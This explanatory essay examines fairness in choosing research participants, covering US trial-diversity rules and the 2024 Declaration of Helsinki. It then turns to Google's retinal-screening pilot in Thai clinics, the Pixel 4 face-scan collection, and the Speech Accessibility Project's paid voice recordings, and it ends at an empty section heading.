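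The draft was only partly restored, which probably explains why lawyers disagree about whether it was restored at all. In June 2026 Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the FDA had not restored it. In May 2026 the page describing the draft was online but its link to the document was dead, according to *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations*, an entry on The Front Room, a small website that tracks clinical regulation.

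Members of Congress from the president's party still want the plans. A report accompanying the spending bill that the House passed in June 2026 directs the FDA to keep implementing the requirement. Such reports are not legally binding, but agencies generally follow them. As of late July, the final guidance was more than a year overdue, and AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026) described its future as unresolved. Newberger and colleagues add that some companies still submit plans voluntarily.

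### What the FDA still asks for

Meanwhile the FDA has kept much of the substance under a different name. Its *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials*, published in final form in December 2025, recommends ways for companies to enrol a "representative population" in drug trials. The characteristics it lists include sex, race, ethnicity, age and place of residence, along with disability, damaged organs, very high or low weight and other illnesses. The 2020 edition spoke of enhancing diversity, but the new one does not use the word.

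*FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, lists practical measures from the guidance, including fewer visits, home visits by nurses, repayment of travel costs, and recruitment at churches, community centres and barber shops. The FDA also suggests that a trial can start with lower-risk patients and widen to others once planned safety checks look good.

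King & Spalding also note that the FDA asks companies to look for differences between groups but does not say how it will tell a real difference from the "play of chance". Without such a rule, a company that enrols more Black patients and finds a slightly worse result among them cannot know whether the difference is real or due to chance.

In July 2026 the FDA followed up with three final guidance documents on cancer trials, which advise companies to drop entry rules they cannot justify (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility*). For example, the Duffy-null blood type is common among African Americans. People who have it tend to have fewer neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, but no greater risk of infection. A trial that requires a standard minimum neutrophil count will therefore exclude many Black patients who are healthy enough to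 take part, even if its rules don't mention race.

| US rule | Whom it covers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH inclusion policy, under the 1993 law | Clinical research funded by NIH | In force, revised in 2025 |
| Diversity action plans, under the 2022 law | Makers of drugs and devices, for pivotal trials | Not in effect, because the FDA has not issued final guidance |
| FDA guidance on participation, December 2025 | Makers of drugs and biological products | Final, but only a recommendation |
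| FDA guidances on cancer trials, July 2026 | Researchers and companies running cancer drug trials | Final, but only recommendations |

The FDA regulates medical AI as a device, and the only measure in the table that would have required companies to set enrolment goals for device trials has never applied. The December 2025 guidance was finalised, but it covers drugs and biological products.

Policy could change direction again. On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed new rules for federal grants. According to *Recognizing that equity, diversity, and inclusion in federally funded health research* (Dingell, 2026), a resolution by a Democratic member of Congress who opposes the proposal, the rules would bar federal funding for research on diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear how that would fit with a 1993 law that requires NIH to include minority groups.

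### The Declaration of Helsinki in 2024

The Declaration of Helsinki made a similar shift while US policy was in dispute. Under its 2013 text, researchers could study a vulnerable group only if the work responded to that group's health needs and could not be done with people who were not vulnerable. Researchers did not have to justify leaving a group out, so exclusion was the safe choice.

The World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki in October 2024, adding a duty to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people from research against the harms of including them. Researchers must give those they include specific support and protection. The revision also recognizes that vulnerability can depend on circumstances and change over time.

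The Declaration does not say how to weigh the two harms, which is hard because one is much easier to see than the other. If a participant has a bad reaction in a trial, it is recorded and linked to that person. If a patient later receives the wrong dose because nobody like her was in the trial, her doctor may never connect the two. Ethics committees see the first kind of harm but rarely the second, so a committee that relies only on its case files will lean towards exclusion.

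### Whether people are unwilling

Researchers have often attributed low minority enrolment to mistrust caused by Tuskegee. The mistrust is real. Alsan and Wanamaker (2018), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, compared Black men's health before and after the 1972 revelations, according to how near they lived to Macon County. They estimated that the news reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half, because older men avoided doctors. The estimate relies on distance and timing, so something else about the region could account for part of the effect.

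People who mistrust doctors in general do not necessarily refuse when a researcher asks them to take part in a study. Wendler, Kington, Madans and colleagues (2006), in *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?*, looked for every published study that reported consent rates by race or ethnicity. They found 20, covering more than 70,000 people, most of them in the United States. In the ten studies that tested a treatment other than surgery, 41.8% of non-Hispanic white people, 45.3% of African Americans and 55.9% of Hispanic people agreed to take part. Only the difference between Hispanic and white people was statistically significant. In three studies that involved interviews or no treatment, 82.2% of African Americans and 83.5% of white people agreed, a gap that could easily be chance.

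These rates cover only people whom researchers invited, so they leave out anyone who never got an invitation because mistrust keeps them away from clinics. The study is therefore good evidence that inviting more people would raise enrolment, but weak evidence that mistrust does no harm.

Other evidence suggests that poor access keeps people out of trials. According to the FDA's cancer centre, fewer than 5% of patients in treatment are enrolled in trials, though more than 70% say they would be willing to take part. In an AJMC interview, Oyepeju Abioye, a doctor who studies consent forms, listed barriers that tend to affect the same people, including unpaid time off work, transport and forms that patients cannot understand. Chien and colleagues cite trials that excluded patients by language or birthplace, and others that excluded them for illnesses more common in some racial groups.

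Whether a group is under-represented can also depend on the stage of research. *Challenging Assumptions About Minority Participation in US Clinical Research* (Fisher and Kalbaugh, 2011) pointed out that most studies of the problem look at trials that offer treatment. It argued that minorities may be over-represented in phase 1 safety trials, where healthy volunteers take an untried drug for a fee and cannot benefit medically. The evidence was necessarily partial, because US law does not require companies to register phase 1 trials publicly. If the pattern holds, the same communities bear more than their share of the risk in early trials and get less than their share of the evidence from later ones. Overall enrolment could then look balanced even though the arrangement is unfair.

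### Whether representative trials change treatment

Alsan, Durvasula, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Representation and Extrapolation*, tested whether doctors and patients care who was in a trial. They showed doctors descriptions of hypothetical diabetes drugs, randomly varying each drug's efficacy and the share of its trial participants who were Black. Doctors who treated Black patients were more willing to prescribe drugs tested on representative samples. The effect was large enough to close the gap in prescribing of new medicines observed in real data. In a second experiment, Black patients changed their beliefs about a drug more when its trial had included more Black participants, which narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in confidence that the drug would work.

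The experiments measured stated intentions about imaginary drugs, so the effect on real prescriptions could be smaller. But they varied the make-up of the trial at random, which is good reason to think it caused the difference. The result also means that excluding a group can do harm even when the drug works equally well for everyone, since doctors and patients who doubt the drug will use it less.

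The same paper explains that the problem persists because people who have gained from past medical advances are cheaper to recruit for the next trial, so companies in a hurry recruit them again.

### Four meanings of fair selection

Appeals to fairness in choosing participants can support opposite decisions. MacKay and Saylor (2020) argue in *Four Faces of Fair Subject Selection* that this happens because people use one name for four separate principles.

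Fair inclusion concerns who will be able to use the findings. Fair burden sharing concerns who bears the risks and inconvenience. Concern for people who are already worse off usually falls under burden sharing. Fair opportunity concerns who gets a chance to take part, which matters when a trial offers a promising treatment. Fair distribution of third-party risks concerns people outside the trial whom it might harm, as the Tuskegee study harmed the wives of untreated men.

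Suppose far more patients apply for a phase 3 trial of a promising cancer drug than it can take, and 5% of the applicants belong to one minority group. A lottery would give every applicant the same chance, and about 5% of places would go to that group. To learn whether the drug works for the group, the company running the trial might need to reserve 25% of the places for it. This would serve fair inclusion but conflict with fair opportunity, because other applicants would have a lower chance of a place. If the drug turned out to be harmful, the group would also bear a disproportionate share of the harm, which is a problem for fair burden sharing.

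The conflict takes a different form in phase 1 trials. A trial open to any healthy adult gives everyone the same opportunity, but the people who need the fee most will fill it. Limiting how many poor volunteers may enrol would spread the burden but deny income to people who want it.

The fourth principle also applies to pregnancy. Chien and colleagues discuss Zika, a virus that usually causes no symptoms in adults but can cause severe defects in an unborn child. Researchers testing experimental vaccines have generally excluded pregnant women to avoid harming the fetus, which leaves the least evidence for the people who most need protection. According to King & Spalding, drug companies and the FDA still generally exclude pregnant women from trials of new drugs and rely on voluntary registries afterwards.

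No formula ranks the four principles, but how much each should count depends largely on the stage of testing. When a drug is untried and participants cannot benefit, burden sharing should count most, and researchers should not recruit mainly from people who have few other ways to earn money. When earlier trials suggest that the drug helps, inclusion and opportunity matter more, because participants may benefit and the results will guide treatment. Fisher and Kalbaugh described the reverse pattern.

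### The objection that drugs work alike

Critics of enrolment goals argue that most drugs have similar effects in people of every race. They consider race a crude stand-in for genetic differences, since most human genetic variation lies within racial groups. They conclude that racial enrolment goals would cost money, delay useful drugs and produce small subgroups in which chance differences could be mistaken for real ones.

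*Racial/Ethnic Differences in Drug Disposition and Response* (Ramamoorthy, Pacanowski and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2013. About a fifth showed some difference between racial or ethnic groups in how much of the drug reached the body or how patients responded. Only a few of these differences led to different prescribing advice.

Some exceptions are serious. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause a life-threatening skin reaction in people with a gene variant that occurs mostly in people of Asian ancestry, and doctors now test for the variant. But this example also shows the limits of enrolment goals, because the reaction is so rare that even a representative trial would probably have missed it. Researchers identified the variant by studying patients who had already fallen ill.

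The stronger reply is that representation matters even when biology is similar. People also differ in their other illnesses, the medicines they already take and whether they can return for check-ups. Alsan and colleagues found that doctors and patients use a trial's make-up as evidence. An entry rule that excludes Duffy-null patients is a mistake whether or not the drug affects them differently. The objection is a reason not to require large, separate trials of every drug in every racial group, and the 1993 law has no such requirement, but it does not justify leaving people out.

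### How far the lessons reach AI

The presumption that a product works alike for everyone is much weaker for AI than for drugs. A pill has the same chemistry for every patient, but an AI system may perform differently when people or conditions differ from those in its training data (distribution shift). These differences are often unrelated to biology and can come from poverty, disability or the age of a clinic's equipment.

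Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Several studies that Dingell cites found that they overestimate it more often in Black patients than in white ones. The error comes from how the device takes its reading, not from a difference in how the two groups' lungs work, and it can make a seriously ill Black patient look well enough to go without supplemental oxygen.

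NIH's three-part rule for phase 3 trials adapts well to AI. If earlier tests show that a system fails one group more often, its next test should be large enough to measure that group separately. If the evidence points neither way, the organisation should enrol enough people for an unbiased estimate. The rule also exempts products with no important differences between groups, but AI developers will seldom qualify, because evidence about a drug holds while its formula stays the same, whereas a software update can make earlier evidence out of date.

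The categories transfer less well to AI pilots. Trial law classifies participants by sex, race, ethnicity and age, and an organisation that copies the list may enrol a balanced group and still miss the failure. The benefits office would do better to count claimants by language, by who wrote the form and by whether they are deaf. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance came closer with its suggestions about disability, income and location, some of which remain in the December 2025 guidance.

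Of medicine's arguments, the one for asking members of small groups to accept more risk applies least to AI. It rests on necessity, because nobody can learn how a drug affects a group unless someone in the group takes it. An organisation that runs a live pilot on a vulnerable group when it could have used old records or a shadow test first cannot make that argument.

Shadow tests are meant only to observe, as the Tuskegee study was, but they can reveal illnesses that need treatment. Suppose a hospital silently runs cancer-detection software on a thousand scans, and the software marks a possible tumour that the radiologist did not report. An unchecked mark is only a guess, and telling every patient whose scan was marked would turn the shadow test into a live one. But once a second doctor confirms a tumour, the researchers know that a patient is ill and untreated. Before the test begins, they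 need to decide who checks such cases, how quickly, and who tells the patient.

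## Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-detecting layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of preventable blindness. Doctors can usually protect a patient's sight if they find the damage early, but early damage often has no symptoms. Health services therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to check for leaking or blocked vessels.

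Thailand has a national programme of this kind but few people to read the photographs. It had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* cites a 2017 report that put actual coverage at about 50%.

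Nurses in public clinics photograph patients' retinas. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that most nurses felt able to recognise a damaged retina but not to judge how severe the damage was. So they emailed normal-looking photographs, often several weeks' worth at a time, to an eye doctor elsewhere, who typically replied within one to two weeks. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and usually heard back within days. The process could take up to ten weeks. This was the standard of care when Google offered software that could grade a photograph in under ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

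### What Google knew before the field study

Google built its model in 2016. It achieved an area under the curve of 0.991 on EyePACS-1, a test set of retinal photographs, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. This means that the model gives a random photograph with diabetic retinopathy a higher score than a random one without it 99.1% of the time. Google's team described its accuracy, which was above 90%, as "human specialist level". In 2018 Verily, a sister company of Google, obtained a CE mark, a European certification that also covered Thailand, for the software.

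Google also tested the model on Thai patients' photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from the national programme. The model's miss rate was 23 percentage points lower than the graders', and its false alarm rate was 2 points higher. Google therefore tried the model on people like its future patients, so the usual complaint about distribution shift does not apply.

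### What happened in eleven clinics

Emma Beede, a user-experience researcher at Google, and her colleagues visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients' eyes and interviewed the nurses before and after the AI software arrived. The work ran alongside a study of the software's accuracy, in which patients had agreed to take part, as Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade.

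Part of the problem was lighting, which varied between the Thai clinics, and some photographs came out blurred or with dark areas. A retinal camera photographs the back of the eye through the pupil, which narrows in a bright room and lets less of the retina show. The English screening programme widens the pupil with eye drops, but these take time to work and blur the patient's vision afterwards. Darkening the room also widens the pupil, but this is difficult in a busy clinic without a spare room.

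Speed and equipment made things worse. Some nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the accuracy study also had problems with cameras and how staff used them. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, the programme was not known to have published accuracy standards for its cameras.

The model rejected images with these ordinary flaws because Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to give no grade when an image fell below a set standard. This precaution is sensible because a blur can hide a small bleed, and a cataract can cloud a photograph of an eye that needs a doctor anyway. But nurses sometimes saw no disease in a picture the software had rejected, and they lost time retaking or editing it.

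Clinics had to upload every image to the remote servers that ran the software, so slow internet connections caused delays even when the photographs were good. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that staff had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. In some clinics, connection problems forced patients to come back another day, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

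When the software worked, nurses liked it. Some hoped to learn from its grades, and others wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues.

### Why the earlier tests missed the problem

The laboratory tests measured how often the model was right about images it could grade. The 2019 comparison used only gradable photographs. In the 2016 work, eye doctors had rated the training and test images for quality, according to *Replication study* (2018), an attempt by other researchers to reproduce Google's result. A clinic needs a different figure, the share of all patients who get a correct answer:

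$$\text{share correctly answered} = \text{share graded} \times \text{accuracy on graded images}$$

A system that grades 79% of photographs and gets 95% of those right gives a correct answer for only 75% of all photographs. A test on pre-sorted images can't measure the share the system is able to grade, because someone has already removed the images that would lower it.

Evidence was available that raw images are often too poor to grade. *Replication study* cites an estimate that only 75% of the photographs in a public collection from EyePACS, an American screening network, were good enough to grade. Google used a different collection, but the estimate suggests that a rejection rate of a fifth or a quarter is common in routine screening, not just in Thailand.

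Google's 2019 test had representative patients, but it did not reflect how nurses took the photographs in the clinics, so adding more Thai patients would not have helped. To reveal the problem, a test had to include the worst-equipped clinics and keep their bad images.

A shadow test would have caught most of these problems. Nurses could have kept emailing their photographs to specialists while the software processed the same files in the background. Google would have learned the rejection rate and the upload times before any patient made an extra journey. Only a live pilot, though, could show how patients and nurses reacted to an instant referral.

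### Who paid for a rejected photograph

Under the study's original rules, patients were automatically referred to an ophthalmologist if the software could not grade their photograph, for example because it was blurred. That meant going to another clinic on another day, a burden for patients who had no car or would lose pay for a day off. The referral could also frighten patients, who might take it as a sign of disease.

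Under the old system, a specialist reviewed such photographs by email and decided whether the patient needed to travel. The new rule removed this step for the images that most needed human judgement, so some patients got a worse service in this respect than they would have had without the pilot.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 need a specialist. The software rejects the photographs of 200 patients, at the same rate for ill and healthy people, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy patients it grades. If every patient with a rejected photograph is referred automatically, 216 healthy people make unnecessary trips, 180 because their photographs were rejected and 36 because of false alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate would prevent only 18 of those trips. If a remote specialist reads the rejected photographs first and can settle three-quarters of them, the total falls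 to 81.

After watching the clinics during the study, Google's team amended the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel. Beede wrote that this cut unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. These patients waited longer for an answer, but diabetic eye damage usually develops over months or years, so a wait of a week or two does little harm to most people. A clinic could also use eye drops and retake the picture, or leave borderline cases to a trained nurse, an option the team was exploring in 2020.

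The original rule could also have harmed patients outside the pilot by making people with serious disease wait longer to see a specialist. If Thailand met its 60% target, it would screen about 2.7 million people a year. Referring a fifth of them because of poor photographs would create 540,000 appointments a year, or 2,700 for each of the 200 retinal specialists if they had to see them all.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens after the software flags a patient. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation of eight commercial systems on records from 201,438 English screening visits. The systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible disease. In the English model, human graders check every flagged case, so a false alarm takes up some of a grader's time. In a clinic that sends flagged patients straight to hospital, the patient loses a day.

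### Nurses who discouraged patients

According to NZ Optics, some nurses in the Thai study discouraged patients from joining because they worried about the time, cost and travel an on-the-spot referral could involve. They were protecting patients who might have found it hard to refuse a nurse's referral.

The patients most likely to hear a nurse's warning were presumably those who lived far away or could least afford a day off. If they stayed out, the pilot would have undercounted the burden on the people who felt it most, and Google would have had less reason to change the rule. The warnings also protected only patients whose nurse thought to give one. Repaying fares and lost wages for any referral that proved unnecessary would have protected people without shrinking the study, and would have moved the cost to Google, which had chosen the threshold.

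The nurses' behaviour is also a finding. Enrolment figures cannot show that staff think a study is a bad deal for their patients. The researchers learned this by being in the clinics and asking.

### The accuracy study of 2018 to 2020

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports the results of screening at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. This was probably the study that Beede's team had worked alongside. The software graded each patient's photographs on the spot and recommended whether to refer the patient. Regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. A separate panel of retina specialists then determined the correct answers, which the researchers used to score both the software and the regional specialists.

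Of 7,940 patients they screened for inclusion, 7,651 were eligible for the analysis. The results for disease serious enough to threaten sight were:

| | Software | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients it caught) | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity (share of other patients it cleared) | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive results that were right | 79.2% | 75.6% |

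The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Out of 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, the software would miss about 9 and the specialists about 15. This is good evidence that the software can read photographs at least as well as specialists under clinic conditions, though Google was one of the study's two funders.

The figures for patient burden are less favorable. The researchers referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. That total includes people who needed a better photograph rather than a doctor. Retinal Physician reports that the software rejected 8% to 39% of images in this study. If that range reflects differences between clinics, a patient's chance of a wasted trip depended heavily on where she lived. The study excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all.

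In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) called wider advantages such as better attendance at follow-up appointments and less work for human graders "implied but unproven". They warned that even if the software found more disease, patients in poorer countries might not be able to get specialist treatment.

Better evidence on attendance now comes from *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), an announcement from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. It reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to go to specialist follow-up as a comparison group. This supports giving patients instant results, though it doesn't show that Google's software would have the same effect in Thailand. It also makes wrong referrals more serious, since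 patients who trust the result will make the trip.

### Where the benefits went

The largest documented use of the system is in India. Aravind Eye Hospitals began working with Google and Verily in 2018, and the software has since screened more than 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, a 2025 study of its routine use. In *Google Research at The Check Up* (March 2026), Hassidim and Chou put the total at over one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia. They gave no breakdown by country, but the Tamil Nadu figure suggests that most were in India.

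Google has licensed the model to companies including Perceptra, a Thai health technology firm, and was working with the health ministry to bring it into public hospitals, according to the trade news site HIT Consultant. At the time of that report, Google's partners in India and Thailand still needed local approvals. They aimed to provide six million free screenings over ten years, or an average of 600,000 a year across both countries. Thailand's share is unclear, but Thailand alone would need about 2.7 million screenings a year to meet its target.

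The patients who made unnecessary trips in 2019 belonged to a population that stood to gain, but Indian patients seem to have gained more so far. The pilot still passes the Belmont Report's benefit test because Thailand had a shortage of specialists, its health ministry was a partner, and its clinics learned about their own conditions. Working there was also convenient for Google because the CE mark covered Thailand, while the company was still waiting for approval in the United States.

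The case for the pilot is weaker on how its benefits are distributed within Thailand. Instant results help only patients whose photographs the software can grade. Patients photographed in poor lighting or with older cameras, and those with cataracts, got the fewest results and, under the first rule, had to make the most trips. Unless a national rollout fixes the lighting and pays for specialists to read the rejected images, the people who bore most of the pilot's burden will also be the last to benefit.

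A later Google study, *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, tested whether a model could predict which patients with little or no eye damage most needed an early return visit. It ran at four Thai centres from September 2019 to January 2020. The researchers also reported results without one large rural site, where they had practical difficulties. At the remaining sites, the model's ranking scored 86.7%, against 73.3% for a ranking based on eye damage and blood sugar. Only 15 of the 567 patients there developed worse disease, so the difference amounts to about two people. Leaving out the rural site is reasonable for judging the model's predictions, but a health ministry deciding whether to buy the model needs the result with that site included.

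## Paying for faces and voices: Google's Pixel 4 scans and the Speech Accessibility Project

Patients who joined Google's study in Thailand got their eyes checked. People who give a company a face scan or voice recording usually get no service in return, so companies often pay them. Google paid for face scans in 2019 so that its Pixel 4 phone would recognise darker-skinned faces, and five technology companies have paid for voice recordings since 2023 so that software would understand people with speech disabilities. Both projects tried to fix a real problem by recruiting the people it affected.

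### The Pixel 4 face scans

Owners of Google's Pixel 4 phone could unlock it by looking at it. Face-unlocking software compares a new scan with one stored on the phone, and it can mistakenly lock out the owner or open the phone for someone else. Both errors may be more common for people with darker skin if developers work mainly with light-skinned faces. Google therefore wanted a varied sample of faces. Two executives told colleagues that the aim was a "fair and secure feature" for all skin tones and face shapes, according to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019).

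Google hired contractors through Randstad, a staffing agency, to scan the faces of volunteers, who received $5 gift cards. On 2 October 2019 the New York Daily News published accounts from several unnamed people who had worked on the project. One said Randstad had sent a team to Atlanta to find Black homeless people, because they were less likely to talk to the media. Another said managers told staff in California to look for homeless people and students, who would probably want the gift cards. The report also described daily quotas. Several workers said managers urged them to rush people through the consent form and to say that the phone was not recording. One worker said the homeless people "didn't know what was going on at all".

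Google acknowledged that it had hired the contractors and wanted a range of skin tones, and it suspended the collection while it investigated. The executives called the reported tactics "very disturbing" but did not confirm them, and said Google had told the contractors to be truthful and to obtain consent. The worker who described the Atlanta order also said that no Google manager was present when Randstad gave it. Randstad did not answer The New York Times' request for comment.

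Google later said, in a statement printed by the television station WTSP, that the conduct had violated its training, its scripts and its policies on voluntary studies, and that it would in future collect such data only on its own sites. The statement did not specify which conduct it meant. Google has admitted that contractors broke its rules, but the claim that they sought out homeless people still depends on the accounts of unnamed workers. Several of these accounts are consistent with each other, which gives the claim some support. The newspaper's photograph of people queuing in a downtown park is weaker evidence because it doesn't show why anyone approached them.

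If the accounts are accurate, the contractors had a good reason to seek out darker-skinned people but a bad reason to seek out homeless people. Google had to scan some darker-skinned people to learn how well the phone worked for them, but homelessness has no effect on how well a camera recognizes a face. The homeless people were chosen because they were available and unlikely to complain, which the Belmont Report warned against. They were also unlikely to benefit, because the phone went on sale at $799.

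Atlanta's city attorney, Nina Hickson, wrote to Google that the possible exploitation of the city's "most vulnerable populations" for commercial gain was "profoundly alarming". In response to wider criticism, Google said it encrypted the scans, used them only for this research and would delete them afterwards. Those safeguards limit the damage from a leak, but they don't help a man who was told the phone wasn't recording, because he has no reason to ask Google to delete his scan.

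Moving the work to Google's own sites lets Google staff hear what participants are told. It also excludes people who live far from a Google office or can't spare the time to visit one, unless the company pays for the journey.

### Who records for the Speech Accessibility Project

Speech recognition software, used for dictation, telephone menus and voice assistants, often fails people with dysarthria. These speech disorders occur when the brain and nerves do not properly control the muscles used for speaking. Common causes include Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and strokes.

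Part of the problem is a shortage of recordings that researchers can share. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that from 2008 to 2023 the largest suitable English collection held 22 hours of speech by 16 people. In that period, the lowest published error rates fell by a factor of five for speakers without dysarthria but by a factor of three for speakers with it. Google had built a larger collection, Project Euphonia, but could not distribute it because the speakers had not consented to sharing.

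The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign started the Speech Accessibility Project to fill the gap, with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The project began recruiting people with Parkinson's in April 2023. That November it added people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles) and speech problems after a stroke. By May 2026 it had moved on to recruiting adults who stutter and adults who are deaf or hard of hearing, according to the Speech Accessibility Project (2026).

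Many of these people did not know the project or did not trust it, and some associated research with bad experiences. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) therefore recruited through nearly 15 organisations that already served them, such as the Massachusetts Down Syndrome Congress and the Cerebral Palsy Foundation. Over three years these partners connected 4,500 potential participants with the study, and nearly 2,000 enrolled.

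On the partners' advice, the team also adjusted the recording software and the prompts for each condition. A participant with Parkinson's might read a long shopping request involving bamboo skewers and teriyaki sauce, while one with Down syndrome might read "Add meat and vegetables for grilling to shopping list." For the newest phase, the project works with Gallaudet University, which serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students, and AImpower.org, a nonprofit that works with people who stutter. In the Speech Accessibility Project's *Project partnering with AImpower.org to recruit people who stutter* (2025), AImpower.org explained its decision to join by citing the disability movement's motto, "Nothing About Us Without Us".

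### Pay, consent and control of the data

Participants earn $60 for every 200 recordings, up to $180 for 600, according to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions*. The project pays in Amazon gift codes. A named caregiver who helps can earn up to $90 on the same schedule. Lingraphica's *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, a recruitment page for stroke survivors, puts the work at about seven hours, so the full $180 comes to about $26 an hour.

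This is a piece rate of 30 cents a recording, so hourly pay falls as the work gets harder. Someone who finds speaking slow and tiring might need 14 hours and earn $13 an hour, even though developers probably need that person's recordings more. Under the published schedule, someone who stops after 199 recordings gets nothing for more than two hours' work. Smaller instalments would make it easier for participants to stop.

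The university's ethics board approved the study. In the first phase, each volunteer met a mentor, a speech-language pathologist, who checked that their speech differed from the typical range and that they understood the consent form, which states that companies as well as universities will use the recordings. Researchers receive data on age, gender, race and ethnicity only as totals for the whole group. Organisations that want the data must sign an agreement not to pass it on or try to identify anyone, and must delete the recordings of anyone who withdraws, according to the Speech Accessibility Project (2024).

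These terms are far better than what the Pixel workers described, but they have limits. Withdrawing removes a person's recordings from future experiments but does not change models that companies have already trained on them. The published terms also do not let participants choose which companies use their recordings. In *Govern With, Not For*, a study of what people who stutter in the United States and China want from such datasets, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that weak governance discourages marginalised communities from contributing.

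Paying caregivers could also lead them to pressure participants. Some participants with Down syndrome or severe disabilities depend on the person who helps them record, and that helper loses up to $90 if the participant gets bored and stops. Caregivers deserve payment, but the project could pay them by the hour, whether or not the participant reaches the next 200 recordings. The mentor's check happens before recording starts, so it would not catch pressure that builds up in the third week.

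Residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington cannot take part because of those states' privacy laws, which protect people from companies collecting their voices without permission. As a result, people with cerebral palsy who live near the university cannot use this project to help fix software that misinterprets their speech, even if they are willing to give permission.

### What the recordings have achieved

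The Speech Accessibility Project says about 2,000 people had submitted recordings by the end of September 2025. According to its *Conduct research through the project* page, the current data package contains 1,090 hours of recordings from about 1,130 people, and about 65 organisations are using it. An earlier release held about 187,000 recordings totalling 415 hours. If the average length is the same, the current package contains about half a million recordings.

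Researchers measure progress by word error rate, the number of words that software replaces, drops or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The measure is useful, but it doesn't account for meaning. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who asks "how do you spell exercise". The error rate is 40% if the software writes "how to spell exercise", which keeps the meaning, but only 20% if it writes "how do you feel exercise", which doesn't.

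Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues started with a speech recognition system that got 3.4% of words wrong for typical speakers and 36.3% wrong for people with Parkinson's. After they trained the same kind of system on 151 hours of speech from other people with Parkinson's, the error rate fell to 23.7% on sentences that were not in the training data. The rate was only 5.2% on sentences the system was trained on, but they rejected that figure as too optimistic because training had made the system more likely to predict those sentences.

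A contest in 2025 produced larger gains. Zheng and colleagues gave teams recordings from the project and tested their systems on 50 speakers whose voices were not in the training data. OpenAI's Whisper, a public system the organisers ran without extra training, got 17.8% of words wrong, while the best entry got 8.1% wrong. All the leading entries further trained an existing public system on the project's recordings. This is strong evidence that the data help, because the gains carried over to new speakers.

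The gains are less certain for some contributors. Speech from people with Parkinson's made up 73% of the contest's training data because the project had recruited them first. The top five systems cut the average error rate from 17.1% to 10.1% for people with Parkinson's and from 16.9% to 7.4% for people with ALS. The test set included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke to give a separate result for each group, so the contest could not show whether software had improved for them.

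People with severe speech problems are also scarce in the early data. Listeners rated 76% of the scored recordings in the first package as normal for intelligibility and only 1.5% as severely impaired. This scarcity matters because the software makes the most errors with these speakers. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites research in which error rates often exceed 30% for moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe cases. Two of the 42 people in the first test still had error rates of 67% and 93% after the extra training. Recruiting people who can manage seven hours of recording will tend to exclude the speakers the software serves worst, even if they have a helper.

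Still, the project offers its participants more benefit than the Pixel collection did. All five companies have promised to use the data to improve their products, and Microsoft has announced accuracy gains of 18% to 60%. The people with Parkinson's who made the recordings already use phones and computers that run this software.

### What a higher fee can and cannot fix

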